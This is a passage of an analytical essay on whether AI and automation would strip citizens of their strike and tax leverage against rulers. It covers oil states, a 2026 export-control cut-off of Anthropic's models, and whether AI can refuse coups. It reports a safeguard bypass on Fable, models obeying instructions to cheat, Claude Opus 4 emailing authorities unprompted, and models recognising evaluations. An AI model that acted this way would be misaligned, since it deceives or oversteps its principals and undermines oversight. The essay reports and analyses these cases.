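| Government clerks | Most office work | Routine cases and drafting | Disputed cases, site visits |

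Telephone operators and printers have lost most of the power they had in 1920. Automatic exchanges now connect calls, and a modern Kapp could publish his manifesto from a phone, though an internet company might still remove it.

Clerks come next. About 155,000 Canadian federal employees struck in April 2023, including some 35,000 at the tax agency. The agency expected few delays to most electronic tax returns because software processed them, but it warned that paper returns would take longer.

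How quickly a government could replace striking clerks depends mainly on what it has already installed. If AI agents already have access to the files and draft each decision for a clerk to approve, a minister could within days let them issue decisions without that approval. The government could run a thousand copies of an agent as soon as it found the computing capacity. If the records are still on paper, or the agents have no access to the payment system, preparation would take months, and the people who know how to do it may be on strike.

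Software would not have solved Kapp's problem at the bank, because he had enough people to count banknotes but nobody with the authority to release them. A modern payment system checks cryptographic credentials instead of a signature, and officials could revoke those credentials or refuse to issue new ones, much as Brecht removed the stamps. That would work only until the engineers who control the system gave Kapp access.

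Power workers have kept much more of their leverage. In May 1974 they cut Northern Ireland's electricity supply as part of a strike against a new power-sharing government, which collapsed two weeks into the strike. The British army did not have the technicians to run the power stations. Operators can now control many wind farms and hydroelectric plants remotely, and software does much of the second-by-second balancing of the grid, so a smaller loyal staff might keep it running in good weather. But repairing storm damage still takes many workers. After Hurricane Helene hit the southeastern United States in September 2024, utilities sent at least 50,000 to restore power.

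### Automating trains, ports and factories

Some physical work continues during strikes if engineers have automated it in advance. On 5 December 2019 French transport workers struck over pensions, and 11 of the 16 Paris metro lines closed completely. Lines 1 and 14, which have no drivers, ran normally. The operator had needed about five years to convert line 1, so it could not have done so in response to the strike. In Western Australia the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless iron ore trains on about 1,700 kilometres of track, supervised from Perth.

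But a driverless train may still need other staff. London's Docklands Light Railway has been driverless since it opened in 1987, yet a strike by its workers closed the whole network for two days in November 2015. Rotterdam has some of the world's most automated container terminals, but in October 2025 a strike by a few hundred lashers, who fasten and unfasten containers on ships, stopped most container handling there for several days. Of all the tasks needed to move a container, theirs was the hardest to replace, and the cranes and driverless vehicles were useless until someone unfastened the containers.

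Road transport is changing quickly. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid driverless rides a week, all in a few American urban areas. These cars could carry some commuters during a transit strike, but they could not deliver coal or unload a lorry. Driverless freight still ran on relatively few routes.

Humanoid robots could in principle fill the gaps, because they can use tools and buildings made for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them worldwide in 2025, or about one for every 900 people who struck against Kapp. The total shipped would pass one million in 2031 if shipments doubled every year, or in 2029 if they tripled. Many of those robots would be in other countries or already at work, so a ruler might not be able to send them to a power station.

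Humanoid robots are limited more by their skills than by their numbers. In one of the best-documented trials, robots from the US company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over 11 months. They ran for about 1,250 hours, roughly seven months' work for one full-time employee, and did one repetitive job in a fixed place. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robots were not yet doing a material amount of work in its factories. The robots have probably improved since then, but none has shown that it can repair a pump at an unfamiliar power station on the morning it arrives.

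The world's factories had about 4.7 million conventional industrial robots at the end of 2024, and these are far more productive. Most are bolted to the floor. They could keep a car plant running without workers for a few hours, until a part jammed or supplies ran out.

A government that has already installed AI systems could replace many striking office workers within days, but it could replace most strikers who do physical work only after years of building. Physical workers would have the most leverage if they could stop something essential before the government could replace them.

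### Could people still stop an automated economy?

Automation may give a ruler's opponents new places to apply pressure. An economy that runs on AI constantly needs electricity and data centres, so a strike at a few sites could stop both ordinary work and the machines meant to replace other strikers. Data centres usually have backup generators, but often only enough diesel for a day or two, after which someone has to deliver more.

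Accidents have shown how far a single failure can spread. In September 2025 a battery fire at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took 647 government systems offline, some for more than a month. That December a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo suspended its service after many of its driverless cars stopped at junctions that human drivers would have got through.

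A ruler who understood this could prepare by storing fuel, keeping copies of important systems in several places, and choosing power and data centre staff for their loyalty. A large data centre may have only about a hundred permanent employees, whereas Kapp faced 12 million strikers.

It is also easier to sabotage these sites than to hold a strike at them. A small group could cut a cable without public support, and this would give the ruler a pretext for arresting many more people. A general strike requires the support of millions, and in 1920 that support helped convince officials, politicians and police that Kapp would lose. If machines had kept the lights on, millions could still have stayed at home, but officials deciding whether to sign Kapp's orders would have seen a city working almost normally.

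## Revenue without workers: oil states and income from AI

A strike costs a ruler money, as the shah of Iran found when his oil workers walked out. Most rulers also depend on people's work when there is no strike, because taxes on it fund the state. If that money came from AI instead, people could lose influence even if they never went on strike. States funded by oil offer the best evidence of what might follow.

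### Why taxes might force a ruler to bargain

Taxing millions of people is hard without some cooperation. They can hide income, work less, move abroad or riot, so a ruler may collect more by offering them something in return. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years, but recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with Scotland. Many historians cite such cases to argue that representative government grew out of rulers' attempts to raise taxes.

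A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. If the argument about taxes is right, its ruler has less need to bargain with them. The political scientist John Waterbury, quoted in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), objected that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy. Taxpayers may therefore also need an assembly or some other organisation to bargain through.

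### What oil did to democracy

Ross tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, with its score five years later on a 0-to-10 democracy scale. He allowed for income, religion, the state's earlier score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In his model, a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the export income goes to private sellers.

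The effect was larger in poor countries. A new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

These comparisons can't rule out that Saudi Arabia would have been an autocracy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. This removes the influence of a country's permanent features, such as geography. They found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic. Ross reported in a footnote to his own article that oil lost its statistical significance when he used a similar method.

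Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data. They also found no strong effect of oil on democracy before the 1970s, but a large one from about 1980. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross think the effect grew because governments took over the profits. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, but governments then nationalised the industry.

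Others doubt there is a general pattern. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any such effect is overwhelmingly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies survive. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* There is better evidence that oil money helps autocrats already in power than that it destroys established democracies.

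### Kuwait and Norway

Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait needed money from the merchants who ran its pearl trade. Around 1910 several of the richest moved to Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler cancelled the taxes to get them back. In 1938 the merchants set up an assembly that tried to control the state's revenue, but the ruler dissolved it within months. After Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, its rulers no longer needed the merchants' money.

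Kuwait has no personal income tax, and most citizens with jobs work for the state. Its parliament was the strongest in the Gulf, and for decades it questioned ministers and obstructed laws. In May 2024 the emir suspended the parliament for up to four years, which put very little tax revenue at risk.

Norway discovered its first big oilfield in 1969, after more than 60 years as an independent democracy. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, according to Drago and Laine's series of essays about AI, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The government saves much of the money in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when they wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. Norwegians still pay ordinary taxes, and they can vote out a government that wastes the fund. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy this, because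 Norway had honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it had oil.

Some autocrats share oil money too. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share more when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan fought an armed rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s.

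Omanis therefore had some power over a ruler who did not need their taxes. But this power came from their ability to rebel, which automated surveillance and weapons would weaken.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think AI could give every government the incentives of an oil state. They call this the intelligence curse.

1. States look after people because people bring in revenue, and because they can threaten a ruler's power by voting or revolting.
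2. A state that taxes work collects more if its people are skilled and productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and fair courts.
3. If AI did most jobs more cheaply, the income would go to the companies that owned it, and states would tax those companies instead.
4. Spending on people would no longer increase revenue. A state that spent its AI income on them might also fall behind rivals that spent theirs on more AI.
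5. People without wages would have little economic power with which to resist.

*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will have a stronger effect than oil has had. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials.

The fourth step is doubtful for democracies. Rich democracies typically spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, although most retired people will never work again. Governments do this largely because pensioners vote. People who are no longer useful to the economy could keep their benefits in the same way, as long as elections still decide who governs. Drago and Laine accept much of this, since they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

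Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove one path from autocracy to democracy. The rulers of South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and within two generations both countries were democracies. A ruler with capable AI could get economic growth without educating people who might later demand a vote. Like the ruler of an oil state, he could also use the income from AI to buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite.

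von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose, describes how elites might turn against democracy. Elites accept it more readily when it costs them little. Automation could raise that cost by increasing inequality, because poorer voters would then have more reason to demand redistribution. It could also remove a benefit, since employers would no longer gain from an educated workforce.

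The review also discusses the theory that elites fear voters less if they can move their wealth abroad, which owners of oilfields cannot do. AI could fit either case, because data centres are hard to move but companies can easily shift software and profits between countries. If they do, their owners have less reason to oppose democracy, but the state also has less to tax. Von Knebel acknowledges that there are few historical cases and many possible explanations, so the review is better at identifying possible changes than at showing how likely they are.

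### How much states depend on wages

Social security contributions brought in 25.5% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Personal income tax brought in 23.7%, and corporate tax only 11.9%. Social security contributions and personal income tax add up to almost half, but people also pay income tax on pensions, savings and their own businesses. In 15 of the 29 countries for which the OECD has a breakdown, wages provided between 60% and 80% of income tax. If 70% is typical, taxes on labour provide about 42% of all tax revenue. Taxes on consumption provide another 31%, and people pay much of that out of their wages.

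This dependence has been growing. Taxes on an average single worker reached 35.1% of the cost of employing them in 2025, the highest since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

Suppose a state collects $360 billion a year, half of it from a 30% tax on a wage bill of $600 billion. AI then replaces workers who earned a third of those wages, or $200 billion, and the whole saving becomes profit. The state taxes this profit at 21%, close to the average corporate tax rate reported by Regfollower, a tax news site. The table shows the state's revenue in billions of dollars.

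| | Before | After, with all AI profit taxed at home | After, with half the AI profit going abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| Taxes on AI profit | 0 | 42 | 21 |
| Other taxes | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 360 | 342 | 321 |
| Share from wages | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The state loses 5% of its revenue in one case and 11% in the other. The real loss would probably be larger, because people without jobs buy less and need benefits. To make up the difference, the state would have to tax AI profit at 30% if all of it stayed in the country, or at 60% if half of it left.

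This state has not become a rentier state. It still gets over a third of its revenue from taxing wages, and because it is short of money, it badly needs the remaining taxpayers to cooperate. The people who lost their jobs have less power because they no longer have wage taxes to withhold.

At the 21% rate, AI profits would have to reach about $1.4 trillion, more than twice the original wage bill, to provide half of the state's revenue. At 78%, the rate Norway charges on oil profits, $385 billion would be enough. A government willing to tax AI as heavily as Norway taxes oil could come to depend on AI revenue much sooner.

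### How near is this?

The writer Benjamin Todd calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so taking all of the companies' revenue would increase its income by less than 2%. If 30% of their revenue were profit, a 21% tax on that profit would raise about $6 billion, or 0.1% of federal revenue.

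If that profit doubled every year, the tax would take about eight years to reach a third of current federal revenue. By then the two companies would be selling over $25 trillion of AI a year, not far below the size of the US economy today. At current tax rates, the United States could fund itself mainly by taxing AI profits only after AI had taken over a very large part of the economy. Its revenue from taxes on wages could start to fall well before that.

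A small country could come to rely on income from AI sooner than a large one. Ireland already gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporate tax, and ten companies, mostly American, pay over half of that. It has remained a stable democracy and started putting some of the money into funds for the future. Like Norway, it had strong institutions before the money arrived.

### Who would collect a tax on AI?

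Most countries do not host a leading AI company, so a tax on AI profits would bring them little. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax that governments would collect where people use AI. AI companies would owe a percentage of what they charge customers for tokens. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens and, if they could not verify it, charge a standard rate based on average use. Companies that run models on their own computers would be harder to check.

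A larger gap in the proposal is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI agents would therefore pay nothing, even though replacing workers reduces revenue from wages. Taxing businesses too would close the gap but slow growth somewhat.

In the simulation described in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a tax on AI reduced output to about 78% of its untaxed level. The tax raised 5% to 25% less than it would have if the supply of AI had not shrunk in response. The simulation also suggests that companies could avoid a US tax on AI providers by moving abroad, but that a country importing AI could still tax the value the AI generates there.

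In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) agree that taxation will have to shift away from labour, and they distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as capital. A general consumption tax would cover the insurer's customers when they bought a policy. But such taxes usually fall hardest on the poor, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out. A consumption tax would also do little to preserve people's bargaining power if the money they spent came from the state.

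### Could people own the AI instead?

AI companies could also pay some of their tax in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, which would make the public a part-owner of these companies. A fund could hold the shares, as Norway's does, and pay people a yearly dividend.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. In 2018 Alaskans elected a new governor who had promised much larger payments. Owning the fund collectively had not given any of them a right to the money, but they could respond to the cut because they had votes.

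A state that lives on taxes or dividends from AI is a rentier state, so these remedies could produce the incentives they are meant to prevent. Irwin and colleagues warn that states which tax AI instead of workers may lose interest in their citizens, and they want governments to pass a token tax before that happens. Acting early could help create rules and habits of sharing the money, as in Norway. But the more money the tax raised, the less the government would need its citizens' work.

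A government could reduce this problem by giving the shares to individuals and taxing the income. It would then have to ask people for money again, and they would have something to withhold. This would work only while courts and police protected people's ownership, because a ruler with loyal or automated forces could take the shares.

AI companies might gain more from the change than citizens or rulers. If five companies paid half of a state's taxes, the government would worry more about one of them threatening to leave than about a tax protest by thousands of people. Oil companies lost similar leverage in the 1970s, partly because they could not take the oilfields with them. A government that seized a data centre would get the buildings and chips, but might not get the models or the engineers who could improve them.

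## Engineers, suppliers and the models themselves: the 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models

A government that replaces its officials with AI needs a supplier, and very few governments can build the best models themselves. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to keep its two most advanced models away from foreigners. Anthropic switched them off for every customer the same day.

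### Eighteen days without the newest models

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations that defend software.

The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter did not detail the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way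 to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

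To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, help from its staff and computing power for tests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to both models returned the next day.

The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic publicly called the order a mistake but obeyed it. A foreign government that rents AI therefore depends on the supplier's government as well as the supplier.

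### What a cut-off would do to a foreign government

The June order did little damage of this kind, because the models had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to older ones. An order covering every American model would do far more damage, though how much would depend on the work. If AI agents prepare a million tax demands a year, losing them for the 12 working days between the order and the return of access would delay about 48,000 demands, which the tax office could send in July. Police tracking an uprising would have no time to catch up, because a political crisis can end within days, as the Moscow coup of 1991 did after three.

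Washington could also cut off one foreign government more easily than it cut off all foreigners. The June order took the models away from Americans too, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. But a supplier knows which accounts belong to a foreign ministry, and closing only those accounts would inconvenience almost nobody in the United States.

The ministry might not know in advance which of its systems would stop working. Greenberg Traurig warns companies that such controls can reach internal tools, agents and any other system that sends requests to the model automatically. Its lawyers advise them to list all these connections, and a government with thousands of agents would have many to list.

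A supplier can also change a model without withdrawing it. Fable's new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. A ministry that used Fable to maintain its software would have got slightly worse maintenance in July, and would have had no say in the change.

The UAE, which wants to move half of its federal government's work to AI agents, is building a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, which means, as Gunitsky points out, that American companies under American law will run the infrastructure behind the country's plans. He compares them to the Varangian Guard, the foreign soldiers who protected the Byzantine emperors. The comparison is partly reassuring for the ruler, since Oracle is unlikely to try to take power in Abu Dhabi. But Washington could stop Oracle's work in an evening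 with a letter, a power no foreign king had over the Varangians.

OpenAI also depends on the Emirates, which control the land and the electricity, and it would lose a very large site if relations broke down. Abu Dhabi also develops its own open models, called Falcon, which it could use for the simpler tasks in an emergency.

### When the supplier set limits for its own government

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had tried to restrict what the US defence department did with its models. It had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for the change. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk,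 which would restrict defence contractors' use of its products.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in force while it considered the case. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the June restrictions came after the Pentagon had flagged the company. The order of events does not show that the first dispute caused the second.

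The six months suggest that the department could not drop Claude overnight. But on the day Trump gave his instruction, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. One company's refusal could therefore delay the government but not stop it, just as a censor who quits is soon replaced. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. If so, the department had accepted roughly the restrictions it punished Anthropic for demanding, and the quarrel was largely about who would have the final say over disputed uses.

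### Engineers whom the ruler cannot check

A ruler who owns his AI systems doesn't have to worry about a foreign supplier, but he needs engineers to run them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians. A general's loyalty is hard to judge, but a ruler can see where the tanks are. He has no comparable way to see whether an engineer has changed which threats a system reports.

Gunitsky gives the example of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, who marched on Moscow in June 2023. Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening, whereas a future ruler would rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay its alerts by a few hours, and the ruler would not know whether the lack of alerts meant that the city was quiet or that someone had delayed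 them.

The ruler could test the engineers by having a second team plant messages from imaginary plotters and count how many the system reported. China's internet regulator checks platforms in a similar way, by posting illegal material on them. If the engineers were hiding one alert in ten at random, a test with 20 planted messages would catch them about 88% of the time. But engineers who hid only the alerts about one general would pass unless some of the planted messages mentioned him.

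AI makes this kind of checking easier than it was a few years ago, because a model can read every change to the code and explain it to the ruler in plain language. He would still have to trust whoever set up the model. A model from another supplier, run by people who do not know the engineers, would help more than asking the engineers' own system to inspect itself.

### What Russia gave its IT workers

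Gunitsky's main evidence that regimes already fear losing such people comes from Russia. On 2 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the government offered IT companies three years without income tax or inspections and loans at no more than 3% interest. Their employees would get cheap mortgages and deferment from military service, according to Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development's *The Russian government announces new measures to support the IT industry* (2022).

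The Moscow Times' *Russia Plays Tug-of-War* (2024) includes interviews from that spring in which one developer expressed disgust at the offer. A team leader noted that the deferment required a degree, which a fifth of the employees at Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, did not have.

Two days after Putin ordered a partial mobilisation on 21 September 2022, the government announced that IT workers could be exempted. Officials listed 195 eligible professions in IT and telecoms, according to ALRUD's *IT accreditation according to the new rules was launched today in Russia* (2022). Even so, 70,000 to 80,000 IT workers left the country after the mobilisation, on top of about 35,000 who had left in the spring, according to a source close to the digital ministry cited in The Bell's *IT exodus* (2023).

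The roughly 100,000 IT specialists who left Russia in 2022 made up around 10% of the country's IT workforce. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies, according to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022). If he was right, Russian companies had lost the labour of about 20,000 people, or 2% of the workforce. His ministry opposed strict limits on remote work, presumably to keep the other 80,000 working for Russian companies.

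The state has since taken back some of the money. In 2025 the finance ministry proposed raising IT companies' social insurance rate from 7.6% to 15%, and the finance minister said the discount had "fulfilled its purpose", according to Kolyandr and Prokopenko in *Slaughtering a sacred cow*. The new rate was in use by June 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Government expands tax benefits access for state-owned IT companies* (2026). The government also planned to end a sales tax exemption for Russian software but postponed this after the industry lobbied against it, according to VATupdate's *Russian IT Industry Retains VAT Exemption* (2025). The mortgages and the draft immunity remained in place.

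Russia thus kept the benefits that matter most to a worker deciding whether to emigrate, which supports the claim that these people are hard to replace. It is weaker evidence that they are praetorians, because the concessions went to a whole industry, including people who write shopping apps, and telecom and media workers could get the mobilisation deferment too. Gunitsky's explanation is that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all. A simpler one is that sanctions had made software developers scarce. The Kremlin could have made the concessions for either reason without fearing that an engineer would blind it during a coup.

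### How much of the engineers' work AI can do

Gunitsky expects AI systems to need engineers for the foreseeable future, but AI companies' own figures suggest that this need is shrinking fast. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Serving models is the work a surveillance agency would most need to keep going.

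Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

A system left alone stops at the first serious fault that nobody can repair, so a success rate of 79% is further from independence than it sounds. The table is based on the assumptions that one serious fault occurs each week and that each repair succeeds or fails independently of the others.

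| Share of faults AI can repair | Average time until one it cannot repair |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 weeks |
| 46% | 1.9 weeks |
| 79% | 4.8 weeks |
| 95% | 20 weeks |
| 99% | 100 weeks |

An improvement from 46% to 79% would give the ruler about three more weeks, while one from 95% to 99% would add a year and a half. OpenAI's tasks are also a rough guide to ordinary maintenance. Keeping a stable system running is probably easier than research at a leading AI company, but engineers who walked out in anger might leave faults that are harder to find than accidental ones.

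At the current pace, within a few years a ruler could plausibly withstand a strike by his engineers lasting several months. But if he rented the AI that did the repairs, its supplier would gain the power the engineers had held. An order like the one in June could then disable his system and the AI that repairs it at the same time.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

The people who make and power the hardware are further from the ruler's reach. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. No ruler outside a few countries can order these people to work, and robots in the ruler's own country would not replace them.

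But chips keep working after their makers stop delivering. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips for 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year. At that rate, a ruler who started with 10,000 chips and could buy no more would still have about 6,200 after five years. A boycott by chip makers would leave him with ageing machines and no room to expand, but it would work too slowly to help a crowd already outside his palace.

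Data-centre crews could stop him sooner, though perhaps not much sooner. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in those 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. The software could move work off a broken machine, but somebody eventually had to replace the machine. With enough spare capacity, a data centre might run for months before the lack of repairs mattered.

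Electricity is different, because a data centre's backup fuel often lasts only a day or two. The table lists these groups alongside the suppliers and engineers. Its times are rough estimates for a government that had made few preparations.

| Who refuses | When the AI would stop | What the ruler could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model supplier | The same day | A model of his own |
| Power workers | A day or two after the grid fails | Stored fuel, a loyal crew, a separate power station |
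| His own engineers | Days to weeks | AI maintenance, a rival team |
| Data-centre crews | Weeks to months | Spare machines |
| Chip makers | Years | A stockpile |

### Models that no supplier can switch off

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a government has a copy on its own computers, the developer cannot withdraw it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

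A three-month lag matters little for most government work, since a model that could sort tax files in September can still sort them in December. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Four days after the June order, Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, argued that restricting Fable would not help, because the problem was the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. A ruler who loses access to a supplier benefits from the same trend.

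To switch models, a ministry has to connect the new model to its files, check its decisions and correct any instructions that don't work with it. This could take engineers weeks if the ministry starts on the night of the cut-off, but it might take only hours if the ministry has kept a tested copy of the new model running alongside the rented one.

The open model also needs hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. One server with eight advanced chips can hold that, so even a poor government could run a copy. But if a civil service had 80,000 officials, each with agents producing 50 tokens a second, and each server could produce 5,000 tokens a second, the government would need 800 servers, with 6,400 chips in total.

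Open weights therefore largely free a ruler from model suppliers, but he still has to obtain chips in advance and needs a constant supply of electricity. They also let him choose among models from several countries, including some whose developers never tried to make them refuse requests like his.

### Whether the AI itself can refuse

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that replacing those soldiers and officials with AI might remove this check. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

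To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These questions are easy to answer when a general cancels an election, but harder in a constitutional crisis where both sides make legal arguments, or when Claude is shown only a small part of the plan. An agent asked to combine two lists of addresses may not be told what the combined list is for, just as a technician who charges a robot's batteries may not be told what the robot will do.

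Anthropic wants Claude to refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, without deceiving or sabotaging the people it works for. Arnold Brecht refused to recognise Kapp and also took the chancellery's stamps. Claude's constitution would permit the refusal but discourage taking the stamps. This restraint is sensible because an AI that sabotaged its users whenever it thought them illegitimate would be dangerous when it was wrong. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models. In 2025 the company released versions for US national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material.

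OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says its models should never be used to facilitate harms such as persecution and mass surveillance. By contrast, China's rules have since 2023 forbidden public AI services from generating content that incites the subversion of state power, so a model that follows them is more likely to refuse requests from protesters than from police.

Written rules are poor evidence of what a model will do, and experiments have mostly tested wrongs less serious than a coup. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues told people and AI models to cheat for someone else, for example by misreporting a die roll to earn money. The models obeyed explicit instructions to cheat much more often than the people did. Those models are now old, and misreporting a die roll is much less serious than arresting a parliament,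 but the result is a reason not to assume that AI will be at least as scrupulous as the clerks it replaces.

Other tests have found the opposite tendency. In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 discovered fraud in a fictional drug company's safety data. Its instructions encouraged it to act boldly, and it emailed the authorities without being asked. Models can also often tell when they are being tested (Needham et al., *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025), so a model that refuses a staged coup might not refuse a real one.

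Whoever controls a model can change such training, so it restrains a ruler mainly when somebody else controls the model.

Where the training holds, an AI's refusal could be more powerful than a person's. When a thousand officers receive an unlawful order, each has to guess what the others will do, and most may obey because they expect to be alone in refusing. A thousand copies of one model, given the same order and the same facts, would probably all decide the same way. The police could not stop them by arresting organisers, because the copies would not need any. But if the ruler's staff found a version of the order that one copy accepted, the other 999 would probably accept it too.

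## Why institutions may delay replacement: China's abandoned Zero Trust system

A ruler may have the models, chips and engineers he needs but be unable to use them because officials or the law prevent it. This institutional friction, which can also come from procurement, habit and liability, delays the use of technology that already works. Several Chinese local governments, for example, switched off Zero Trust, a system that had helped catch thousands of corrupt officials.

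### How officials got rid of the software that watched them

The Chinese Academy of Sciences built the system with the Communist Party's internal control bodies, according to Chen, in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, a South China Morning Post report from February 2019. The researchers called it Zero Trust. It could search more than 150 protected databases in central and local government, and it worked roughly like this:

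1. It mapped each official's relatives, friends and other connections.
2. It looked for unusual events, such as a jump in an official's bank savings or a relative's bid for a government contract.
3. It calculated how likely each event was to involve corruption.
4. If the result passed a set threshold, it alerted the authorities, who checked it and decided what to do.

From 2012, the system caught 8,721 officials committing offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

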